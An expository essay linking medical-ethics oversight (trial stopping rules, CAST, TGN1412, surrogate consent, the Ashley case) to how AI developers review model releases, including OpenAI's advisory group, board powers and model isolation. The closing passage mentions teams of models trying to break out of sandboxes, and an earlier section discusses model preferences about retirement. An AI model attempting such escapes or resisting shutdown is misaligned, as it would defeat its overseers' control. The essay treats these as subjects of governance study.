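An alternative is to use the same limit at every look. The statistician Stuart Pocock worked out such limits, though he advises against using them. For five looks, the limit is 2.41. A constant limit makes it easier to stop early but harder to show a benefit at the end, so the trial needs more patients. In one worked example with four looks, a trial needs 165 patients in each group if nobody looks before the end, 168 with limits like O'Brien and Fleming's, and about 195 with limits like Pocock's.

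A trial of the drug AZT shows how the limits work. Researchers tested whether AZT stopped mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and planned to include 636 mother-baby pairs. After 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had HIV, which gave a z score of 4.03. The researchers had 57% of the planned data by then, and the score was far above the limit of 2.63 for a look at 60%. The same score would not have exceeded the limit after a fifth of the data.

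### The CAST heart trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a treatment that many doctors already believed in. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and regulators had approved three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, because they suppress such heartbeats. Some doctors thought it unethical to give these patients a placebo. The investigators were so confident that they proposed a statistical test that could detect only benefit.

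The trial's data and safety monitoring board approved a plan with limits for harm as well as benefit, but chose not to know which group was taking the drugs. In September 1988 it saw that 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. According to the University of Washington lectures, the z score was 3.43, above the 3.22 limit that the new plan would have set if it had been in force. The members decided that the trial should continue whichever group was taking the drugs, and they stayed blinded.

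By April 1989 there were 48 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests, 35 of them in the group that had been doing worse. The z score of 3.22 now exceeded the limit of 2.97. The board asked which group was which and learned that the 35 had been taking the drugs. It ruled out mislabelled pills and a failure of the random allocation, and found that the harm was not confined to one kind of patient. The harm appeared to come from encainide and flecainide, so the trial dropped those two and continued with moricizine. The moricizine part ended in 1991, after 15 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 on placebo.

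Between the two meetings, there were 16 deaths or cardiac arrests in the drug group and 10 in the placebo group. The delay may therefore have caused about six of them, although numbers this small are very uncertain. The lectures attribute the delay to the blinding. A board that doesn't know which group is which has to consider both possibilities, and its members' prior beliefs have the most influence when it does. CAST suggests that reviewers at an AI developer, who might be similarly tempted to ask for test results with the model's name removed, would lose more than they gained by doing so.

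The choice of limits also mattered, because CAST's plan set lower early limits than O'Brien and Fleming's. In April 1989 the board had about 16% of the events it expected, and under the five-look O'Brien–Fleming plan even a look at 20% requires a z score of 4.56. Had the board applied that standard to harm, its score of 3.22 would not have triggered a stop. Requiring very strong evidence makes much more sense before announcing that a drug works, when a mistake would send a useless treatment to many patients, than before protecting people from a drug that seems to be killing them. When the trial continued with moricizine, the board accepted a false alarm rate twice as high for harm as for benefit.

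### A risk that approval missed

TGN1412 was an antibody meant to stimulate the immune system, and animal studies had found no toxic effects. The UK medicines regulator and a local ethics committee both approved its first trial in people, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. On 13 March 2006, staff began infusing eight healthy men, starting each man ten minutes after the one before. Six received the drug and two received a placebo.

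*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) describes what happened to the six men who received the drug. Five developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. The men's blood pressure dropped after about four hours, and within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

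The infusions were ten minutes apart, so the eighth started 70 minutes after the first. At least five of the men had begun their infusions before the earliest headache could appear, and a headache alone would be unlikely to have stopped the trial. If staff had treated one man and waited a day, the drug would have harmed one volunteer rather than six.

After its inquiry, the regulator blamed the drug and not the study design. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, disagreed in the BMJ article *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, arguing that treating the volunteers one at a time could have spared some of them. The two explanations are compatible, since the drug caused the reaction and the schedule determined how many people had it.

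The official inquiry, by an independent Expert Scientific Group, came closer to Collier's position. According to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*, the group recommended giving new agents to participants one at a time, seeking outside expert advice on applications for higher-risk drugs, taking a broader approach to calculating the dose, and considering carefully whether healthy volunteers are suitable subjects. Applied Clinical Trials' *Trial Catastrophe Lends Impetus to Reform* adds that the recommendations cover a drug's first use in people rather than all early trials, though the group also urged caution when a high-risk drug is given to a distinct new population.

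Treating people in sequence protects them only if the interval between them is longer than a serious reaction takes to show. The Northwick Park volunteers also received their infusions one after another, but too close together. Reviewers of a staged release face the same problem, since a week with a hundred users will reveal little about a failure that usually takes a month to appear.

### Surgery for mental disorder

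Staged dosing limits how many people a mistake can hurt, but it does not protect the first patient. The law can instead make an irreversible treatment harder to begin. In England and Wales, section 57 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* does this for operations that destroy brain tissue or its functioning.

The patient must consent. Three people appointed by CQC, the health and care regulator for England, must then certify in writing that the patient can understand the nature, purpose and likely effects of the operation and has agreed to it. One is a doctor who is not in charge of the patient's care or the treatment, and the other two must not be doctors. The appointed doctor must also certify separately that the treatment is appropriate, after consulting a nurse and another professional who have been involved in the patient's treatment. CQC says that even patients who are not detained need this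 second opinion.

An IRB decides by majority, but here the patient or any one of the three certifiers can stop the operation. Consent and medical merit are also judged separately under the section. A layperson can judge whether someone understands and agrees, and two people from outside medicine may notice deference to a doctor that another doctor would take for granted. Because nobody else can consent on the patient's behalf, someone too ill to decide cannot have the operation, even if it might have helped.

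In the Australian state of Victoria, neurosurgery for mental illness requires the person's informed consent and the approval of the state's Mental Health Tribunal, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Neurosurgery for mental illness*.

The *Mental Health Act 2025* amends section 57 but keeps this structure. The appointed doctor will also have to certify that the person in charge of the treatment evaluated the alternatives, helped the patient take part in the decision, and considered the patient's wishes and the views of others close to them. The Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025. Mental Health Law's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* did not list either of the sections that amend section 57 among those taking effect that day or on 18 February 2026.

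The 2025 Act also shows how an emergency exception can preserve review. It covers urgent electroconvulsive therapy, which passes an electric current through the brain to treat severe mental illness. Doctors may use the urgent procedure to save a patient's life or, if the treatment is not irreversible, to prevent a serious deterioration. A patient who can decide and has not consented may receive the therapy only if an independent doctor certifies that these conditions hold. If exceptional circumstances delay that doctor's appointment and the patient's life is at stake, the treating clinician may sign the certificate instead. The hospital must report each treatment given this way, and the regulator must publish the number every year, so frequent use would be noticed.

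### Whether ethics review works

Most of these rules are supported by good reasons rather than measured results. Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of the research on IRBs found that studies had not measured whether the boards protect participants. This doesn't show that the boards fail to protect them, because the effect is hard to measure. Where the law requires review of every study, researchers have no unreviewed studies for comparison, and a dangerous study that a board refuses leaves no injuries to count. Some investigators probably also write safer protocols because they know a board will read them.

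Ethics consultation, the advice that hospital ethicists give on disputed treatment, is easier to test because a hospital can offer it for some patients and not for others. In 2003, Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomised trial of these consultations in intensive care. The consultations did not change how many patients died, but among those who died in hospital, patients with a consultation spent fewer days there and fewer on a ventilator. Non-binding advice can therefore change what doctors do. But the doctors had no product to launch, so the trial is weak evidence of how advice would affect a company that does have one.

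The case for monitoring boards is stronger, because a randomised trial includes a comparison group. In CAST, the placebo group revealed that the drugs were causing deaths that would otherwise have looked like ordinary deaths from heart disease, and stopping the drugs protected the remaining patients. But CAST is one famous case, and it doesn't show how often boards stop a trial too late or without good reason.

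IRBs could gather better evidence about how well they judge risk with little extra work. Investigators already have to report unanticipated problems. If board members recorded how likely they thought serious harm was when they approved a study, the institution could later compare those estimates with the reports. An AI developer could do the same with each release, although it would need many releases for a meaningful comparison.

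## Who may decide for those who cannot consent

Under Section 57, nobody may consent to brain surgery for mental disorder on a patient's behalf. For most other treatment, when a patient can't decide, a surrogate (someone with the authority to decide for them) may do so. Hospitals often need surrogates. *Who Decides When a Patient Can't?* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that nearly 40% of adults in medical wards and residential hospices, and over 90% in some intensive care units, lack the capacity to decide about their own care.

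Technology developers also make decisions for people who have no chance to agree or refuse. Medicine's rules on who may consent for someone else, and to what, help in judging a developer's claim to act for the public.

### How a surrogate gets authority

Suppose a stroke leaves a woman confused, and her doctors propose an operation. They must first establish that she can't make this decision. The Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act*, guidance from a British regulator of health research, describes the two-stage test that applies in England and Wales. The person must have an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and it must leave them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. An unwise choice does not prove incapacity. The woman may be able to choose her breakfast but not decide about surgery. She may also recover enough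 to decide next week, which is a reason to postpone any decision that can wait.

If a patient can't decide, her doctors look for an advance directive, a legal document in which she recorded her wishes or appointed an agent to decide for her. An appointed agent normally ranks above relatives. *When advance directives clash with family consent*, which proposes a procedure for China and Korea, defends this order by arguing that a patient's choice of representative is better evidence of her will than a family tie. But according to DeMartino and colleagues, only 20 to 29% of Americans have an advance directive.

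When a patient has left no directive, American doctors turn to state law on default surrogates, people who may decide even though neither the patient nor a court chose them. DeMartino and colleagues compared the laws of the 50 states and the District of Columbia as of March 2016. Of these 51 jurisdictions, 41 provided for a default surrogate, and 35 of those had a mandatory order of priority. In seven of the 35, the order covered only decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Spouses, children and parents always ranked among the highest. The lower ranks varied more, with 23 laws allowing a friend to serve.

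The doctors must then find the person at the top of the list. *Locating and Identifying Third-Party Decision-Makers* asks how hard they must try, for example whether several unanswered phone calls are enough or they must also send a certified letter. The answer may depend on how urgent the patient's condition is.

A fixed order is quick to apply but can pick the wrong person. The woman's husband might rank above the daughter who has cared for her, even if he has hardly spoken to his wife for years. West Virginia lets the clinician choose whoever seems best qualified, including someone of lower rank. Only five of the 35 states with a fixed order provided a way to challenge a surrogate outside court, so in most of them the daughter would have to go to court. If the woman had several daughters who disagreed, 14 states would follow the majority and seven would require consensus. In Alaska, according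 to *Default Surrogate Consent Statutes*, if the daughters are deadlocked, the doctor in charge decides.

If nobody suitable is available, a court can appoint a guardian. Whoever takes the role, someone should check for conflicts of interest. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* acknowledges that everyone has some conflicts but says surrogates should not have fundamental ones that could stop them from following the patient's wishes or promoting her interests. The most common legal restriction is on health care providers, whom 35 states bar from serving or allow to serve only in limited cases. Thirty jurisdictions require a surrogate to be able to make complex medical decisions, but none explains how a doctor should assess this ability in someone who is not their patient.

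### Consent to research

A surrogate who consents to research may be agreeing to something that won't help the patient. Federal rules in the United States leave the choice of surrogate mainly to state law. Under an older version of the rules, the Department of Health and Human Services acknowledged that most states had no law specifically on surrogate consent to research. Where no law applies, the current version accepts whoever the institution's own policy allows to consent for the patient outside research (45 CFR 46.102(i), *Definitions for purposes of this policy*, 2020).

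This is practical, but it lets a hospital that wants to enrol patients write the policy on who may consent for them. A hospital can also use its policy to limit what surrogates may consent to. Under Boston University's *Legally Authorized Representative for Research* (2017), an agent with general authority over health care may consent only to procedures that could directly benefit the patient, but an agent the patient appointed specifically for research may consent to whatever the appointment covers.

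In England and Wales, by contrast, nobody can consent to research other than drug trials on behalf of an adult who lacks capacity. Under section 32 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the researcher must consult someone who cares for the person unpaid or takes an interest in their welfare. This adviser, called a consultee, need not be the nearest relative. If the researcher can't find one, they must nominate someone with no connection to the project.

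The researcher asks the consultee whether the person should take part and what the person would probably have wanted. If the consultee advises that the person would have declined, the researcher must leave them out or withdraw them, although treatment may continue if stopping it would put the person's health at significant risk. The consultee can stop a person's participation but cannot approve it, since a favourable opinion doesn't oblige the researcher to enrol anyone and an ethics committee must have approved the project in any case.

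Article 31 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), which governs drug trials in the European Union, requires a legally designated representative to consent for a patient who cannot. The trial must relate directly to a condition the patient has, and researchers must be unable to get comparable data from people who can consent. They may not offer the patient or representative any inducement beyond compensation for expenses and lost earnings.

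| | US research | England and Wales, excluding drug trials | EU drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks for an incapacitated adult | A representative under state law or, failing that, the institution's policy | A consultee | A legally designated representative |
| Effect of a yes | Consent | Advice to the researcher | Consent |
| Effect of a no | The person does not take part | The person does not take part, if they would have declined | The person does not take part |

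Both European systems also give weight to the patient's own reactions. Under the Health Research Authority's guidance, researchers in England and Wales must not do anything the participant appears to object to, except to protect the participant from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. The EU rule is narrower, requiring investigators to respect an explicit refusal from a patient who can form an opinion and assess the information, so it might not cover a patient who only pulls an arm away.

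### Substituted judgement and best interests

A surrogate with authority still needs a standard for making decisions. *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare* gives the usual order. The surrogate first follows any instructions the patient gave earlier. Without such instructions, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the surrogate applies the best-interests standard and chooses what is best for the patient.

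Substituted judgement and a best-interests test can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose surgery would probably give a man several more years but leave him needing a permanent feeding tube, which he had told his family he would never accept. Under substituted judgement, his wife should refuse the operation, even if she thinks he was mistaken and dreads losing him. Under a best-interests test that put most weight on survival, she might agree to it. According to *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care*, Australian law used to rely on a combination of medical advice and best interests but now mostly favours substituted judgement.

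Substituted judgement doesn't work for someone who never had capacity. For example, a man of 40 who has never understood language might need dialysis, in which a machine cleans his blood for several hours at a time. He has no past opinions about medical treatment. His sister can't work out what he would choose, because he can't make the choice as he is, and if she imagines him able to reason, she has to invent a different person with different interests.

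The best-interests standard gives her more evidence to consider. She can ask whether he will live longer, whether the needles frighten him, and what he enjoys on the days between treatments. His distress during a first session would be evidence about his interests even though it is not a refusal. But the judgment also depends on the values of whoever makes it. A sister who finds his life sad may value extra years less than a carer who sees him laugh every morning would.

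The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone deciding for someone who lacks capacity to consult others, including any agent or court-appointed deputy. Decision-makers comply with the law if they follow the required steps and reasonably believe that the decision is in the person's best interests. The Act therefore regulates the process of deciding more than the outcome.

### How well surrogates predict a patient's wishes

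Substituted judgement also assumes that surrogates know what patients want. Researchers can test this by asking patients who can still answer for themselves which treatment they would want in a hypothetical illness, and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

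On a question with two possible answers, random guessing would be right half the time, so the surrogates' 68% accuracy was about a third of the way from guessing to perfect. If 68% of patients gave the same answer, always naming that answer would have been just as accurate. However, the studies used hypothetical scenarios. A patient's answer to a questionnaire may not match what they would want when ill, and in that case some of the surrogates' "errors" were not errors about the patient's real wishes.

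Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pointed out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that no advance directive, however detailed, can cover every situation. They proposed that hospitals survey many people about treatments and use the answers of those similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what that patient would choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp and colleagues suggested adapting a language model to the patient's own writing and other personal data, so that the prediction would draw on the individual and not only on a group.

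One objection is that relying on a statistic about similar people may not respect the patient, even if the statistic is accurate. If 80% of women her age refuse a treatment, this doesn't show that she has any reason to refuse it. Using her own messages to make the prediction partly answers that objection but creates a privacy problem. She may also have written them when she was healthy and had never thought about the illness. Testing is difficult too, because developers can compare predictions only with the answers of people who can still give them. The studies of human surrogates have the same weakness.

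Patients may also care about things other than accuracy. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* ends with the question of whether relying on relatives has other benefits for patients and families. Some people would rather have a spouse decide, even wrongly, than have a hospital follow a computer's prediction. A reasonable compromise is to give the surrogate the prediction as evidence and let the surrogate decide. A predictor would offer little for the man who needs dialysis, since he has no earlier preferences to predict.

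### Limits on a surrogate's power

Since surrogates can be wrong or have conflicts of interest, the law limits what they may agree to. In research, the main limit is a cap on risk when the patient isn't expected to benefit. Różyńska (2025) explains in *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation* that most ethical and legal standards bar such research on people who can't consent unless it involves only minimal risk and burden. In England and Wales, the risk must be negligible and the research must not be unduly invasive or restrictive. The EU also requires some benefit for people with the same condition and lets member states ban such trials.

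The US definition of minimal risk compares a study's risks with those of daily life or routine examinations, while the EU rule compares them with those of the standard treatment for the patient's condition. On one reading, a trial for patients whose usual treatment is already dangerous could meet the EU test but exceed the US limit.

A similar limit on risk applies to research with children, though parents usually have more authority than other surrogates. Under the US regulations reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), a parent gives "permission" and the child must also assent if capable. Research that does not directly benefit the child may involve slightly more than minimal risk only if it is likely to yield important knowledge about the child's condition, and both parents must normally agree. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* requires anyone who reaches adulthood during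 a trial to give their own consent before continuing.

For some treatments, the law does not let the surrogate make the final decision. In Washington State, a guardian needs a court's permission for electroconvulsive therapy or involuntary antipsychotic medication, and parents need it to sterilise a child with a developmental disability. Alaska limits a surrogate's authority over abortion, sterilisation, psychosurgery and organ removal. Most of these procedures are irreversible, and the history of forced sterilisation shows that families and institutions have sometimes put their own interests first.

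In an emergency, there may be no time to find someone to decide for the patient. An FDA rule, 21 CFR 50.24, allows some emergency trials without anyone's consent. The patients' condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer participants a prospect of direct benefit. Getting consent must also be impracticable because of the patient's condition and the short time available for treatment. Within that time, researchers must still try to reach a representative or, failing that, give a family member the chance to object.

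Before the trial, the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. They must also publicly disclose the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand, and the results afterwards. The consultation can reveal objections the researchers missed, but it isn't collective consent, because the people who attend a meeting have no authority to consent for a neighbour who later collapses, and they may not resemble that neighbour. The review board still has to decide, and the other safeguards still apply.

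The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* has a narrower exception for urgent research, which applies only while the urgency lasts. The researcher needs the agreement of a doctor who is not involved in the project or, if there is no time to get it, must follow a procedure that the ethics committee approved in advance.

### The Ashley case

In 2004, doctors at a children's hospital in Seattle removed the uterus and breast buds of a six-year-old girl and then gave her high doses of oestrogen to stop her growing. Ashley, as her parents called her in public, had a severe brain disorder of unknown cause. *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability* (Gunther and Diekema, 2006) reports that she couldn't sit up, walk or use language, and that her specialists expected no significant improvement. She smiled and vocalised when shown affection.

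Her parents asked for the treatment because they wanted to keep caring for her at home. They feared she would become too heavy to lift and "strangers" would have to take over. They later wrote online that a smaller body would be more comfortable and would let them include her in meals, car trips and other family activities. Removing her uterus would spare her menstruation. They also believed breasts would cause discomfort and a risk of disease, and Relias Media reported that they worried breasts would interfere with harnesses and lifting equipment. The parents denied that they were trying to make their own work easier.

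The hospital's ethics committee met the family and the doctors in May 2004 and concluded that the likely long-term benefit to Ashley outweighed the risks. Its recommendations weren't binding. The committee also told the parents that it had no authority to decide whether the sterilisation was legal, and advised them to get a lawyer and seek a court review.

Ashley was sterilised without the required court review. *Investigative Report Regarding the “Ashley Treatment”* (Carlson and Dorfman, 2007), written for a federally mandated disability watchdog in Washington State, traces how the mistake happened. Her parents' lawyer wrote that they needed no court order because sterilisation was not the sole purpose of the treatment, and her father gave the letter to the doctors. The surgeon thought the letter satisfied the requirement for a "court review", and said he had confirmed this with the hospital's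 medical director before operating. The investigators did not interview the medical director.

A court order was necessary because Washington's Supreme Court had ruled that parents couldn't authorise the sterilisation of a child with a developmental disability on their own. A judge had to hold a hearing at which an independent person represented the child, and then find clear and convincing evidence that sterilisation was in the child's best interests. Ashley had no such representative. Everyone who decided was a parent, a doctor or someone connected with the hospital's review, and nobody had the job of arguing against the treatment. The committee had correctly identified the need for court review, but no one was responsible for checking that it had taken place before the surgery.

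HeraldNet's *Hospital admits girl’s hysterectomy wrong* reported that the hospital acknowledged breaking state law. The hospital disciplined no one and described the problem as a system failure. It agreed to require a court order, and the end of any appeals, before sterilising a patient with a developmental disability or limiting their growth. It also agreed to notify the watchdog of such requests, monitor prescriptions for high doses of hormones where medically feasible, and add a disability rights advocate to its ethics committee.

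The legal violation didn't settle whether the treatment was good for Ashley, since a court might have approved it. Gunther and Diekema argued that her interests and her parents' coincided, because a child who is easier to lift will probably be moved more often and spend more time with her family, and may be able to stay at home longer. They also argued that being short would do her no social harm, because she would never hold a job or form a romantic relationship. They thought the risk of blood clots was acceptable, and wanted a panel of specialists to consider each future patient.

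Their evidence for the benefit was thin. They had treated one child for a little over a year and had not measured her quality of life. They predicted that treatment could make a five-year-old boy of average size up to 60 centimetres shorter as an adult, but acknowledged that they had no experience to base this on. Earlier studies of tall adolescent girls had mostly found reductions of 2 to 10 centimetres. Carlson and Dorfman also noticed that the article did not mention the removal of Ashley's breast buds, so its readers could not judge the whole treatment.

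The disability-rights criticism goes beyond the missing court order. Carlson and Dorfman considered the treatment discriminatory because nobody would have sought it for a child without disabilities. This argument is too broad, because it would also make providing a wheelchair discriminatory. A stronger version is that doctors would not remove a healthy child's organs to make her easier to care for, and should need an exceptional reason to do this to a disabled child. The American Academy of Pediatrics' policy supports part of this objection. Carlson and Dorfman quote its view that the inconvenience of normal menstruation is generally not a good reason to sterilise someone.

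Critics also distrusted review that took place only within the hospital. Jeffrey Brosco, a paediatrician, told American Medical News (2007) that the medical profession had not done enough to protect disabled people from discrimination, so "we should want outside control in each case". *Update on concerns about the rising use of the “Ashley treatment”* (2012), published by the US disability-rights organisation DREDF, collects further criticism, including an essay by Anne McDonald about her own experience of attenuated growth.

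An independent representative could have pressed the parents and doctors on alternatives, such as better lifting equipment or paid help at home. The representative could also have examined each part of the treatment separately. One reason for the hysterectomy was to avoid bleeding and extra medication during the hormone treatment, so the case for one irreversible step depended partly on the decision to take another. The parents had a conflict of interest because they would be caring for Ashley, which was a good reason for someone else to test their judgement, even though they may have been right that she would benefit.

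### Who can speak for the public

The executives of an AI developer aren't authorised to accept a release's risks on the public's behalf, even if they sincerely believe the release is good for the public. A medical surrogate gets authority from the patient, the law or a court, and other people can challenge it, whereas executives get theirs from the company. Executives also know little about what most affected people want, and they have a stake in the decision. Even a very accurate prediction of public opinion wouldn't give them the authority to decide for the public, just as a stranger who correctly guessed a patient's wishes wouldn't become her surrogate.

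No company gets consent from everyone it affects, and a rule requiring unanimous agreement would stop nearly all new technology. Carmakers, for example, sell cars without asking every pedestrian, but they don't decide alone how much danger pedestrians must accept. Legislatures and regulators set safety standards, and courts can award damages. For an AI developer, too, complying with such laws is a better basis for imposing risk than an executive's claim to act for humanity. Where no such law applies, the executive may be legally free to proceed but still lacks the public's permission.

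People who use a model can speak for themselves to some extent. A company can tell them about the risks and let them refuse, and their complaints are evidence of what they want. But their agreement doesn't cover anyone else. Someone who accepts the risk of sharing private data with a chatbot can't accept, on a hospital's behalf, the risk that another person will use the chatbot to attack it.

Bystanders need a different kind of representative, because most don't know the decision is being made. A developer could consult people from the groups most exposed to a given harm, such as hospital cybersecurity staff if the model is good at hacking. As with emergency research, consultation would improve the decision without amounting to consent. The groups will also disagree among themselves, so a representative could not give one substituted judgement for several million people as they might for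 a patient, who at least in principle has one set of wishes.

The consultee in English research law is a useful model. A company could ask someone with no stake in a release to speak for the affected group, and treat that person's objection as binding but their approval only as advice. Giving outside members of a company body this veto would protect bystanders better than asking them to approve the release on the public's behalf. However, the representative might block a release that most of the group would have welcomed.

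Future people have no present wishes to consult, so a representative can only argue from interests that future people will almost certainly have, such as health and the ability to correct their ancestors' mistakes. These interests support caution about irreversible decisions in particular, but not blocking everything, because future people may also benefit from a medicine or technology that arrives earlier.

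### AI systems whose moral status is uncertain

A few researchers and companies have begun to ask whether an AI system itself could have interests that someone should represent. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, though they don't claim that present systems are. They recommend that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness or robust agency, and prepare policies for treating them with an appropriate level of moral concern.

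In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, Anthropic also intends to interview the model about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models. Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences.

The interviews are weaker evidence than a patient's advance directive. A model's answers depend on its training and on how the interviewer phrases the questions, and nobody has established that the answers express wishes. The company also has a conflict of interest, because it trains the model, conducts the interview and decides what to do with the result. An outside interviewer would reduce this conflict but would be just as uncertain about what the answers mean.

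Keeping the weights is easier to justify because it doesn't depend on interpreting the answers. A company that stores them can reconsider if researchers learn more, which it couldn't do after deleting the only copies. The case for giving a model a representative with stop authority is much weaker. That person could obstruct a shutdown needed to protect people, who certainly have interests, on behalf of a model that may have none.

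## How AI developers review training, internal use and release

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures for an outsider to trace a release from the first test results to the final approval. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group advises them beforehand, and the board can reverse the decision. It is much less clear who approves training and internal use.

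OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. Appendix B of its 2025 Preparedness Framework sets out who recommends and who decides. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and referred readers to Appendix B for details of how it decides on deployment. OpenAI has been rewriting the Preparedness Framework since August 2026, but its November description of its procedures still mentions the same advisory group and board committee.

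### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, applies to every frontier model the company plans to release. It also applies to internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems, and to an existing model if a major change, such as publishing its weights, makes its earlier safety reports out of date. If staff can't tell whether the framework applies, the company's advisory group decides.

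Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. After reading it, the group may conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it hasn't, or that the question needs more research. Staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. For the biology model, the safeguards might include training it to refuse dangerous requests and giving only vetted laboratories access to its full abilities.

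If the group is confident in the safeguards, it recommends release. Otherwise it can ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. An IRB can refuse a study, but the framework doesn't list a plain recommendation against release. The group could get much the same result, though, by proposing conditions that the company can't yet meet. The group must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

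The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership can accept the remaining risk and release the model against the group's advice. It can also decide without the group's participation, because under Appendix B the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final word within the group. A chair who wants another term therefore has a reason to avoid displeasing Leadership.

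The group's protection against harmful releases depends on how often leadership follows its objections. Suppose that the group objects to 80% of harmful releases, that leadership on its own would approve 50% of them, and that their mistakes are independent. If leadership always follows the group's objections, 10% of harmful releases go ahead. If it follows half of them, 30% go ahead, and if it follows none, 50% do. In general, the share that goes ahead is 0.5 − 0.4f, where f is the share of objections that leadership follows. In this example, f matters as much as the group's skill, and outsiders have no figures from which to estimate f.

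| Person or body | Role in a release | Can it stop the release? | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who test the model | Write the reports | No | The advisory group and leadership |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the risk and advises | No | Leadership |
| Chief executive or designee | Decides and accepts the remaining risk | Yes | The board |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Can review decisions and demand information | It can delay a release, under a 2024 description | Not specified |
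| Board | Oversees leadership | Yes | Nobody named |

The advisory group has no binding power over release, but it makes the final decision on some smaller matters. It decides whether the framework applies to a model, as described above. Any employee can also propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if colleagues disagree about disclosing it, the group decides, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November description.

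OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions make it difficult for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards unnoticed, but its leadership would still judge the overall risk and may be under pressure to match the rival's launch.

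### What the board can do

Under Appendix B, OpenAI's board may "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". It could therefore stop a release that leadership had approved or, at least on paper, order one that leadership had refused. Hospital officials, by contrast, can overrule an IRB only to block a study.

Appendix B doesn't require leadership to wait for the board before releasing a model. If the model runs on OpenAI's own servers, the board can still have it withdrawn, although the model may already have done some harm. But if OpenAI publishes the weights, reversing the decision the next day achieves almost nothing. A sensible rule would delay publishing weights until the board had agreed or a fixed period had passed without an objection from the board.

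It is also unclear which board Appendix B now refers to, because OpenAI wrote it before reorganising in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. Each has its own board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, which presumably inherited the power to reverse decisions. The Foundation also holds a significant equity stake in the company, so it gains financially when a successful release raises the company's value, even though its directors are supposed to put its charitable purpose first.

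Descriptions of the committee's power differ. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee and the full board would oversee launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Under Appendix B, the committee has a right to review decisions, but only the board can reverse them.

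These accounts are compatible if "final say" means the last chance to object, but not if it means that the committee must approve every model, because Appendix B contains no such requirement. The difference matters when the committee is busy or badly informed, because a model that needs approval has to wait, while one that only faces a possible objection can go ahead.

The committee's role in writing the rules is also weaker than OpenAI first announced. In 2024 the company planned a single safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the 2025 framework, the advisory group recommends changes and leadership decides on them. Under the 2026 OpenAI governance framework, staff show the committee any material changes to that framework "for oversight" and publish them with reasons within 30 days. The committee may have approved any of these documents, but the written procedures don't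 require it to.

### Moving from research to internal use and release

OpenAI trains and tests a model in isolation before conducting two safety reviews, one before internal use and one before public release. During the isolated stage, the company doesn't yet trust the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI isolates the model using restricted software environments, virtual machines and a network cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

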